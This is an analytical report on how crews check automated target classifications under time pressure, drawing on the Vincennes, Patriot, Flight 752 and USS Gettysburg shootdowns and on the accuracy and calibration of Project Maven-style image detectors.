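A crew has to finish checking before the object reaches the last safe firing point, the distance at which a launch would still stop it in time. If the object is now at distance *R*, the last safe firing point is at *R*₀, the closing speed is *v*, and reporting and launching take *t*₀, the time left for checking is

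$$T = \frac{R - R_0}{v} - t_0$$

Crowe estimated that Flight 655 was closing on *Vincennes* at 5 to 6 miles a minute. Rogers first planned to fire at 20 miles but waited, and the missiles launched when the aircraft was about 10 miles away. At six miles a minute, the aircraft would have taken 100 seconds to fly from 20 miles to 10. Judging by the recorded distances, about 15 of those seconds passed between the turn of the firing key and the launch, so Rogers had about 85 before he turned the key. If asking a question over the crowded headset circuit and hearing the answer took 20 seconds, he had about 65 left.

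The console operators had more time than the captain, Rogers. According to Crist's comments in the US Department of Defense report, 7 minutes and 5 seconds passed between the ship's first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision and made his final choice in less than one minute. An operator could easily have completed a two-minute check early in the flight, but it was too late to wait for one by the time Rogers made his final choice.

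Crist and Crowe both defended Rogers partly because he had little time, but this defence works better for some checks than for others. Comparing two altitude readings takes about ten seconds, so someone could have exposed the false report of a descent even in the last minute. Sending a fighter to look at the aircraft would have taken far too long unless one was already close. Crowe rightly wrote that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, but he also recommended that a senior air-warfare officer confirm important reports, especially those that arrive just before the firing point.

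The last safe firing point depends partly on whether the captain wants time for a second shot. Between launch and impact, the missiles from *Vincennes* covered about 8 miles while the airliner covered 2, so they flew about four times as fast. To hit such an aircraft no closer than 5 miles away, a ship would have to launch when it was at 6.25 miles. If the captain wants time for a second shot and needs 10 seconds to see that the first has missed, the first has to meet the aircraft at 7.25 miles, so the ship has to launch it when the aircraft is at about 9. That leaves 28 fewer seconds to check the classification. Crowe called this kind of reserve "fire depth" and cited it as one reason Rogers had to act quickly.

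### More tracks than time

If each track takes 30 seconds to check, one operator needs 180 seconds to check six. An aircraft flying six miles a minute covers ten miles in 100 seconds, which gives the operator time to finish only three. Two operators could finish all six in 90 seconds if they never had to wait for the same radio channel or officer.

Real systems hold many more tracks than this. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, could handle 90 to 125 tracks at once, according to Army figures reported by UPI (2003). At 30 seconds each, even 90 tracks would take one person 45 minutes, so a person or a machine has to select the few that someone will look at.

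Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, tested several ways of dividing this work. Their 24 participants, recruited from schools and universities in northern Virginia, watched aircraft symbols move down a screen and decided which ones to shoot. Each aircraft took about a minute to reach the firing line. At low load, six aircraft were on the screen and a new one appeared every 11 seconds. At high load, there were 15, and a new one appeared every 4 seconds. These intervals were also the average time a participant could spend on each aircraft without falling behind.

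The computer used four cues, including altitude and the IFF reply, each of which was right 60% of the time. Participants could also use a fifth, the side of the screen the aircraft flew on, which was right 76% of the time. The instructions included the location of the enemy airbase, but participants had to learn for themselves how reliable the fifth cue was.

In the manual condition, every aircraft started as "unknown" and the participant made every decision. In the override condition, the computer labelled every aircraft friendly or hostile, and the participant could reverse the label. In the screening condition, the computer labelled an aircraft only if at least three of its four cues agreed, and left the others "unknown" for the participant to classify. Chinnis and colleagues calculated the score of a computer working alone.

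The published scores cover only the aircraft on which the computer's cues split two against two. The best policy for these was to follow the fifth cue, and the table shows how often the responses matched it.

| Division of work | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 74.6% | 61.3% |
| Override | 71.7% | 64.5% |
| Screening | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Computer alone (calculated) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

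At low load, the three conditions that involved a person did about equally well. At high load, performance fell in the manual and override conditions but hardly changed with screening. The statistical evidence that screening outperforms manual work is strong, but its advantage over override is less certain, since a gap that large would appear by chance about 7 times in 100.

The rate at which aircraft with evenly split cues arrived may explain why screening helped. About 35% of the aircraft had such cues, so when a new aircraft appeared every 4 seconds, one of these arrived about every 11.6 seconds. At low load, participants had coped with all the aircraft at almost exactly that pace.

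In the override condition, the computer had no basis for labelling those aircraft either, so it chose "friendly" or "hostile" at random and displayed the usual symbol. Participants could not tell from the symbol whether four cues agreed or the computer had guessed. When the computer labelled such aircraft "unknown" instead, participants could see which ones to check in the few seconds they had.

Screening sends people to the cases where the computer's evidence conflicts, so it does not protect against an error on which all of that evidence agrees. The published scores do not cover this weakness. On about one aircraft in five, three of the computer's cues agreed but the fifth cue pointed the other way. Following the fifth cue was the better choice, though it was right only 58% of the time. The screening program gave these aircraft firm labels, which would have drawn attention away from them.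 Unlike most real crews, participants saw hostile aircraft half the time and learned at once when they had made a mistake.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

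The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. It was coming straight towards them, and they had about one minute to decide what to do. They interrogated the track by IFF, got no reply and launched.

Patriot's screens displayed the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The icon for an anti-radiation missile left the crew with very little to judge, because it settled identity, classification and intent together. An aircraft labelled hostile might still be leaving or on patrol, but an anti-radiation missile on course for a radar has only one plausible purpose.

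The computer had compared the track's flight profile with criteria based on many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. These criteria were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The computer used the absence of an IFF reply as one of the characteristics for identifying hostile missiles. When the crew interrogated the track and got no reply, they were therefore repeating one of the computer's tests rather than checking its classification independently. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not show in the cockpit. The ground crew had tested the equipment successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any interrogation during the mission.

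The battery could interrogate aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft were using. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado would not have replied in Mode 1 either.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it fired automatically. The wider air picture might have shown the crew a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. But the crew had about a minute to decide, and an answer relayed through another unit could easily have come too late.

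The crew could also have waited. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the symbol was right, waiting would have let the missile hit them, and Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among the causes. The board's account is more useful for preventing another shootdown because transponders will keep failing, and under the same rules and criteria, another aircraft with a failed transponder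 on a similar descent would face the same risk.

### The F/A-18

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot needs an operator's approval to fire, while in automatic mode the operator can only veto a launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that after the Tornado shootdown, batteries left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before any launch. The system could still select a target, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

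On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted them to prepare, but because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker switched on near the expected target. There was no missile to find, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

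The official summary differs. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it said that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but it gave no further detail.

The difference affects which check could have worked. If the batteries were tracking the jet, an IFF reply or a flight plan might have revealed whose it was. If the track was false, an IFF query would have gotten no reply, and the crew would have needed to know whether an unaffected radar detected a missile there. Hawley's version is plausible. In a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, described crews seeing spurious ballistic missiles on their screens. Agreement between two batteries would have been weak confirmation if the same interference had affected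 both.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this criticism hindsight. Being able to abort gives operators the interceptor's flight time as extra time to check the classification, but this helps only if someone is still looking for evidence after the launch.

### Rare errors and one minute of panic

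The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's part in the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and about 60 Patriot units were deployed, so the board estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

If every unit had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. A computer that misclassified one in a million of them as a missile would have produced two or three false missiles, compared with the nine real ones that Patriot engaged. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements were mistakes.

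The Defense Science Board also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. The board judged this approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

Training had followed the same priorities. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that Patriot's control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army had reduced training time and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War. Crews practised rote drills, which left them poorly prepared for anything else.

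Major General Michael Vane, a Patriot commander, described the job to the laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The time-budget formula assumes that the operator can start checking at once. If someone who has watched an uneventful screen all night needs 20 seconds to work out what is happening, only 40 seconds of a one-minute budget remain for checking. An experienced operator may need fewer seconds for this, so training can leave more time to check.

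### What happens when nobody finishes checking

When time runs out, the default is to hold fire under control by approval and to fire under control by veto. In the example with six tracks, three remained unchecked. Suppose the computer had labelled all six hostile. In the two traffic mixes used earlier, 16% of hostile labels were right when hostile objects were rare, and 89% when they were common. The table shows the average result for the three unchecked tracks.

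| Hostile labels that are right | If the default is to fire | If the default is to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2.5 harmless objects attacked | 0.5 hostile objects let through |
| 89% | 0.3 harmless objects attacked | 2.7 hostile objects let through |

The better default also depends on how bad each mistake is. If *p* is the chance that an unchecked track is hostile, *M* the harm from letting a hostile object through and *F* the harm from attacking a harmless one, firing does less harm on average when

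$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, *p* has to exceed 50% to justify firing. If letting a missile through is ten times as bad as firing by mistake, *p* only has to exceed 9%, so firing by default would be justified even if only 16% of the labels were correct.

Commanders in 2003 had better grounds for firing by default on ballistic missile symbols than on anti-radiation missile symbols. Of the eleven tracks Patriot engaged in 2003, ten were classified as ballistic missiles, and nine of those were real missiles. The eleventh, classified as an anti-radiation missile, was the Tornado. One case is weak evidence, but the British board's criticism of the criteria supports the same conclusion.

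Operators also need to know whether the system will fire or hold fire by default. Patriot's automatic mode held fire when the launchers were on standby and fired when they were ready. The tactical director's order switched the default from hold to fire, apparently without his realising it, under an arrangement no more than 11 days old. The experiment by Chinnis and colleagues created a similar risk of confusion. Typing an aircraft's number marked it for destruction in the manual condition, but in the override condition it reversed the computer's label and could save the aircraft. The participants had a practice session before each condition, whereas the batteries changed their procedure during a war.

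Rules and habits can make firing the default when a check is unfinished, even if the equipment requires approval. *Vincennes* could not fire at Flight 655 until Rogers turned his key. But Crowe argued that Rogers had every right to suspect that the aircraft was linked to the gun battle until someone proved otherwise, and "the proof never came".

The accounts of the Tornado leave some doubt about whether the equipment was set to fire automatically. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they had to approve it. Hawley writes that the system could "remain" in automatic mode afterwards, which suggests that it would have fired without them. The mode may not have mattered much, because a crew that trusted the symbol and had permission to defend itself was likely to fire after a minute with no new information.

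### When delay also kills

Crowe considered the Silkworm, an anti-ship missile, the most serious threat to shipping in the Gulf in 1988. Its crew could launch it from land at a few minutes' notice, and it would reach a ship in seconds.

A rough calculation shows how little time such a weapon leaves for checking its classification. Suppose that a missile flying 10 miles a minute first appears on radar 15 miles away, and that the ship must hit it at least 2 miles out with an interceptor that flies 25 miles a minute. The ship must launch by the time the missile is 2.8 miles away, 73 seconds after it appears. If launching takes 15 seconds and the radar needs 16 to 30 seconds to form a reliable track, the crew has 28 to 42 seconds to check the classification. If four missiles arrived together and each check took 30 seconds, one person could check only one of them. If the system held fire on unchecked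 targets by default, the ship would be undefended against the other three.

Ballistic missiles are harder still. Hawley, a sharp critic of how the Army used Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that these engagements are too fast and complex for people to control directly. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little may hold it back when many missiles arrive at once. The results in 2003 support using automation against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

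The same record is weaker evidence for firing automatically at anything that resembles a missile. The nine missiles were spread over about 30 days, not fired in one mass attack, and many friendly aircraft were flying. The Defense Science Board therefore recommended more operator control, although it expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would leave operators even less time to use that control.

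Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The Patriot cases only partly support this. The crew could not redesign the display or rewrite the classification software. But hours or days earlier, commanders could have loaded the Mode 1 codes, delayed putting the battery into action until its communications equipment arrived, or routed returning aircraft away from Patriot's field of fire. None of these measures would have used any of the minute the crew had to decide.

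After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for it. Patriot launched no more interceptors in that war, and no more ballistic missiles came within its range, so the new rule was never tested against one.

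## Identification faults that the display does not reveal

The Patriot crew in 2003 got no IFF reply from the Tornado, most likely because the aircraft's transponder had lost power. A crew can also miss replies because its own equipment has failed. The operator then sees the ordinary symbol for an aircraft that hasn't replied, with no sign that the fault is in the crew's own equipment.

Suppose a ship far from any air route tracks 10 hostile and 90 friendly aircraft, and 5% of the friendly ones fail to answer identification queries. The silent group then contains all 10 hostile aircraft and 4 or 5 friendly ones, so about 69% of it is hostile. If a fault in the ship's receiver or computer loses half of all replies, the silent group contains about 47 friendly aircraft and the hostile share drops to 17%. Only the number of silent tracks on the screen changes. A crew that doesn't know about the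 fault will think each silent track is about four times as likely to be hostile as it really is.

A crew can detect a fault like this from several tracks together, but not from any single one. Suppose the crew already knows that ten aircraft are friendly. Three or more of them will fail to answer only about 1% of the time if the equipment is working, but 96% of the time if it has the fault. An operator deciding about one unknown track, however, is probably not counting how many others have failed to answer.

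### Stale, missing and misaligned evidence

A gap in radar coverage can cause the system to lose an aircraft's identification. When the echoes stop, the computer typically keeps moving the symbol along its last course for a while and then drops the track. In a four-minute gap, an aircraft flying at 150 metres per second covers 36 kilometres, which is much too far for the computer to connect the next echo with the old track. The computer instead starts a new track with a new number and without the "friend" label. The operator sees a contact appear at close range without warning, as a low-flying missile does when it comes over the horizon.

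A reply can also be lost inside the ship. Even if the antenna receives it correctly, it still has to pass through a decoder and several programs before it reaches the right track. If one of them fails, the ship's systems may register no reply from the aircraft, and the pilot, whose transponder is working, has no reason to suspect a problem.

A misaligned radar still detects aircraft but shows them in the wrong direction and on the wrong heading. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off for Kyiv, and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization wrote in its final report, in March 2021, that the unit had changed position and its crew had not realigned the radar with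 north. The resulting error was more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to approach Tehran from the southwest. The unit's message to its command centre did not get through, and the unit fired without permission.

If a radar's bearings are all wrong by 100 degrees, an object 10 kilometres away appears about 15 kilometres from its true position. Its range, height and speed and the distances between aircraft remain correct, because the whole picture has rotated. The crew can discover the error only by comparing the picture with something outside it, such as a landmark, a known airfield or another radar. Raw video from the same antenna would not help, because the error rotates the echo and the symbol by the same angle.

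Canada, which lost 55 citizens on the flight, objected that Iran's report offered little hard evidence and described the errors without explaining why they had happened. This objection is strong, because the radar's misalignment explains where the airliner seemed to come from but would not have hidden its climb. Misalignment also doesn't explain why nobody checked the radar's direction after the move, or why the crew fired without an answer from its command centre.

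### When other units repeat an identity

A data link lets one ship's mistake appear on every other ship's screen. *Navy Interoperability*, by CNA, an American research organisation that works for the Navy, describes a hypothetical case in which a destroyer, a radar plane and a fighter pilot all track the same jet and exchange data about it. Each display shows a different position, course or identity, and one shows two aircraft. None of the officers knows that the displays differ. CNA calls this situation "incredibly common".

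People can notice when displays disagree, but when the link works perfectly, all the displays show the same identity, and an officer may take their agreement for confirmation. In the earlier example with 10 hostile tracks in 1,000, three independent hostile labels would make it nearly 99% likely that a track was hostile, but one label that two other ships have copied leaves the chance at 16%. An officer who hears "hostile" from two other ships therefore needs to ask where they got the label.

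Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, by Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes the message with which every unit on Link 16 reports its own location and identity. The Navy calls it *PPLI*, for precise participant location and identification. A friend symbol based on this message is much better evidence than a label assigned by an operator on another ship, because the message comes from the aircraft itself. If the message stops arriving, the ship's radar may still track the aircraft, but the track may then look like any other unidentified contact.

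### USS Gettysburg

At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December 2024 (22 December in the Red Sea), the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired a missile at an American F/A-18F Super Hornet that was about to land on the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*. The two crew members ejected just before it hit, and both survived. By 11:26, the ship had fired at another Super Hornet and missed. It also targeted a third but did not fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) takes this timeline from the Navy's 152-page investigation, released in December 2025. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions, so the public record contains less detail about individual operators than Fogarty's report on the *Vincennes* did.

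The crew of *Gettysburg* thought the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. They had good reason to expect missiles, because the *Truman* group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles, sooner than the crew expected.

The crew of *Gettysburg* had much less reason to know when their own aircraft would return. The ship was in charge of the group's air defence, but according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), it had sailed with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. A shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The crew had no part in planning the strike, and several people in the combat information center did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. A return schedule helps identify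 aircraft without relying on IFF or the data link, so not knowing it removed a check that could have worked when both failed.

Both had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of intermittent IFF faults. One involved the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar measurements from ships and aircraft into shared tracks. The names of the faults suggest the following effects.

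| Fault that crew members reported | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Stale IFF video | An old reply stays on the screen after the aircraft has moved |
| No Mode 5 video | The encrypted reply of a friendly aircraft does not appear |
| IFF not correlating with CEC | A reply arrives, but the computer does not attach it to the shared track |
| IFF spiral tracks | The display shows a path that the aircraft is not flying |

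The faults were intermittent, so a crew that found the equipment working in the afternoon would have learned little about whether it would work that night. Several crew members told investigators that IFF problems were frequent, so the crew as a whole had reason to distrust it. But nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and TWZ writes that the people on duty during the shooting did not know IFF wasn't working.

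Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. It had been back for more than two hours when *Gettysburg* fired, so the outage cannot explain why the jets had no friendly label at 11:25. It may have contributed indirectly, because a crew that has just seen a link restored is likely to assume that it works. The investigators listed a problem with the PPLI messages among the ship's deficiencies, and Eyer had heard that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at the time. According to a Business Insider article that Ubiratã Online reposted, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that connects *Gettysburg* with other units early in the deployment, which affected identification and track reporting, among other functions.

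### The last minutes

Commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships during the Houthi attack. The change surprised the captain of *Gettysburg* enough that he called his superiors about it. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unanswered, and people aboard *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Someone tagged the two Super Hornets that the ship would later fire at as "unknown".

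Several sources of information were weak at the same time. A helicopter was landing on *Gettysburg*, so the crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the first launch. The Navy's E-2D radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. A new shift was also taking over in the combat information center, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the incoming operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Such gaps tend to occur together because jets return, helicopters land and tired crews hand over when a fight appears to be ending.

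The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed probably did more damage than any one fault. An operator who believes this has no reason to question a missing IFF reply and can only take "unknown" to mean an enemy or a stray civilian. The jets' flight path would have supported this reading, because a plane about to land on a carrier descends towards it, much as a missile aimed at the carrier would. Eyer adds that the group was under an air warning that required ships to shoot down anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such an order, losing the friendly label is almost as dangerous for an aircraft as being wrongly labelled hostile.

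In Eyer's more detailed account of how the label disappeared, at least one operator received an encrypted friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. The ship then shut down a large part of its radar to protect the helicopter and lost track of the jet. When the ship detected the jet again, an operator identified it as a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming anti-ship missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions, but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer.

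Eyer published this months before the Navy released its investigation and does not name his sources. The official findings include the reduced radar coverage and the faulty IFF, but only his account supports the friendly reply and the stuck message. The sequence he describes is plausible because a gap in radar coverage can cause a track to lose its identity in this way.

Eyer also claims that the ship's missile system automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before each launch and will not fire if it gets a friendly reply. If the reply is lost between the antenna and the weapon system, this safeguard fails along with the display. The safeguard could even make the crew less careful, because an operator who knows about it may conclude that if the system permits a launch, the target cannot be a friend.

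### Who could have stopped the second missile

At about the time of the first launch, the strike group's lawyer saw "blue tracks", presumably friendly symbols, on what others had identified as an enemy missile. Air Force Times does not report which display the lawyer was looking at or how long the tracks had been blue. At least one screen in the force apparently showed the correct identity, but the crew of *Gettysburg* did not act on it. A disagreement between displays helps only if someone notices it and can reach the person about to fire.

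Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that people on *Gettysburg* were confused about what the ship was firing at and ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Eyer writes that somebody had also announced on the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through the noise. The battle watch captain, who could have stopped the engagement on the strike group's behalf, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

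An order after five minutes was far too late, because the ship had fired both missiles by 11:26. Someone had to recognise the mistake and stop *Gettysburg* within about a minute of the first launch. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. He had the authority to veto it, but vetoing an attack already under way requires understanding the situation faster than the crew that is firing.

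The crew of the second jet saw the first explode and then a missile turn towards them. The pilot accelerated, and the missile's motor burned out before the missile passed about 100 feet from the aircraft. The Washington Times writes that the missile deactivated before impact. The aircrew's description better fits a miss, and none of these accounts says that anyone on *Gettysburg* aborted it.

### Faulty equipment or a crew that failed to question it

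The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), names too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" as causes, the last meaning people on the cruiser did not speak up strongly enough. It mentions no equipment fault. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the malfunctions of the IFF and the E-2D's radar.

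The investigation doesn't support that claim. In the passages that TWZ quotes, the investigators list the condition of the ship's IFF and Link 16 equipment among the circumstances of the captain's decision, and they also judge that decision to be wrong. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, similarly told Task & Purpose that the ship was not tracking aircraft properly and that its crew was not well enough trained.

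The investigators also found that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shooting. This is compatible with faulty equipment, because the strike group consists of many people on several ships. The lawyer could see a friendly track. An operator on *Gettysburg* could at best have heard this information over a noisy radio circuit, and could not have retrieved the IFF reply if the computer had dropped it.

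Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that the investigation also criticized people for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is fair to the extent that crew members had seen IFF fail many times and still treated a silent track as meaningful. It is less fair to operators who had just come on watch and had not been told about the current malfunction. But even without any knowledge of IFF, they could have asked the carrier whether all its jets had landed.

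After the shooting, the Navy discovered that the software fault in how IFF worked with other systems affected more than one ship. A senior officer told reporters that it was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The Navy spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Eyer had already written that the program delivered to *Gettysburg* held up three kinds of message: encrypted IFF replies, PPLI messages and reports from electronic warfare operators. He also claimed that the Navy had not told the ship about these faults. The later statements support him on the IFF software, but they do not establish what the Navy had told the ship.

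A software fault shared by many ships also weakens the check a crew can make when it doubts its own IFF, which is to ask another ship to interrogate the aircraft. The second ship has its own antenna and operators, so this would normally count as an independent test. If both ships run the same faulty software, however, two missing replies may be little better evidence than one. A pilot's voice on the radio, or a deck crew's count of the jets that have not yet returned, would not depend on that software.

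### Tower 22, Kuwait and other open cases

Defenders can also mistake an enemy aircraft for a friendly one. On 28 January 2024, a drone struck Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers. American officials first suggested that the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. Officials later said instead that it had flown too low for the base to detect.

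The two explanations for the Tower 22 attack call for different fixes. If the defenders saw the drone but mistook it for their own, they needed a way to tell the two apart, such as a reply from the American drone or a fixed return route. If they never detected it, they needed better sensors, and more careful use of symbols would not have helped. Mistaken identity was an early suggestion, so Tower 22 is weak evidence of how often a false "friend" label lets an attacker through. Such an error would still be hard to catch, because a crew has little reason to keep checking a drone labeled friendly.

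The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, which all six crew members survived, is also hard to interpret. A Greek report by Zougla cites a *Wall Street Journal* story in which three people familiar with the early findings said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three jets by mistake. Reuters could not verify the claim. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* uses the case to warn about AI but leaves the cause of the losses open. If the newspaper's sources are right, a fighter pilot fired the missiles, and investigators would have to establish what that pilot saw, what ground controllers had said, and whether either had relied on an identity from a data link.

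Even less is known about an American F-16 that crashed into the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026. According to Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026), which cites the New York Times, US Central Command was investigating whether friendly fire had brought it down.

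## AI systems that mark targets in images and on maps

Radar operators usually can't see the aircraft they are judging. Software that marks vehicles and buildings works from drone video or satellite pictures, so the officer who approves an attack could in principle look at the object. The image helps only if the officer opens it, has time to look, and can tell what the object is.

### From pixels to a box, a label and a score

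These programs are *neural networks*, long chains of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers collect images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. A training program then adjusts the numbers until the network's output closely matches those boxes and names. The network learns whatever features distinguish the named objects in those images, which may include the colour of the ground behind them.

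In a common design, the network computes thousands of candidate boxes for each new image. Every box has four numbers for its position and size, and one number *z* for each kind of object in the training images, plus one for "background". A formula called *softmax* converts the *z* values into scores that add up to 1:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If *z* is 3 for "rocket launcher", 1.5 for "lorry" and 0 for "background", the launcher's score is about 79%. The program drops boxes that score below a threshold, so an object with only low-scoring boxes goes unmarked, just as a weak radar echo gets no symbol. Where several boxes overlap on one object, the program keeps the one with the highest score. The user sees a single box labelled "rocket launcher", perhaps with the 79%.

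With video, the software repeats this for every frame, which caused problems in Project Maven, a US Defense Department project started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. In Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, says the first boxes in Somalia flickered on and off and marked everything in view, so analysts quickly stopped using them. If a network finds an object in 80% of frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second, the box is missing from about six frames every second. Linking the boxes into a track stops the flicker, but the software may then swap two objects, as a radar tracker can.

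The developers also had to choose whether to mark targets with a box or a coloured blob. A blob could cover the weapon on a person's shoulder, which the analyst needed to see.

### Why a score of 79% need not mean a 79% chance

Scores are *calibrated* if, for example, 79% of the boxes with a score of 79% are right. Softmax does not guarantee this, because it only makes the scores add up to 1. Training tends to push scores too high, since it keeps raising the score of the correct label even after the network has the label right. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that many modern networks were overconfident. They corrected much of this by dividing every *z* by one constant, which they fitted on images kept out of training. With a constant of 2, the launcher's score drops from 79% to 59%, although the picture and the label do not change.

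This kind of correction is valid only for scenes like those the engineers used to fit it. Like a radar label, a box is also less likely to be right where real targets are rare.

Objects unlike anything in the training images cause a worse problem, because the scores cover only the kinds of object on the list. Suppose the training images contained no truck-mounted concrete pumps, and one drives past with its long boom folded. The network has to divide its score among "rocket launcher", "lorry" and "background". If the boom triggers the launcher features twice as strongly as a real launcher does, the *z* values could double to 6, 3 and 0, and the score for "rocket launcher" would rise to 95%. An officer who read 95% as near certainty would trust this box more than the one on the real launcher.

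Models can also be worse at recognising familiar objects in new surroundings. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Manson told Hendrix that sea spray on a camera lens could make the software lose a ship.

### Accuracy figures, most of them history

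Very few figures for Maven's accuracy are public. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) gives one for the early deployment in Somalia. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

| What was measured | Result | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's early detections in Somalia | Wrong more than half the time | About 2018 | Kraus |
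| Maven, all conditions | About 60% of objects correctly identified | Published 2024 | Air Force Times |
| Human analysts | 84% of objects correctly identified | Published 2024 | Air Force Times |
| Maven in bad weather or poor visibility | Under 30% | Published 2024 | Air Force Times |

"60% correctly identified" could mean that Maven found 60% of the objects in the images, or that 60% of its boxes had the right label. A commander needs the first figure to judge the risk of missing targets and the second to judge the risk of mistaken attacks. The 84% figure shows that people who look at the image itself also misread it.

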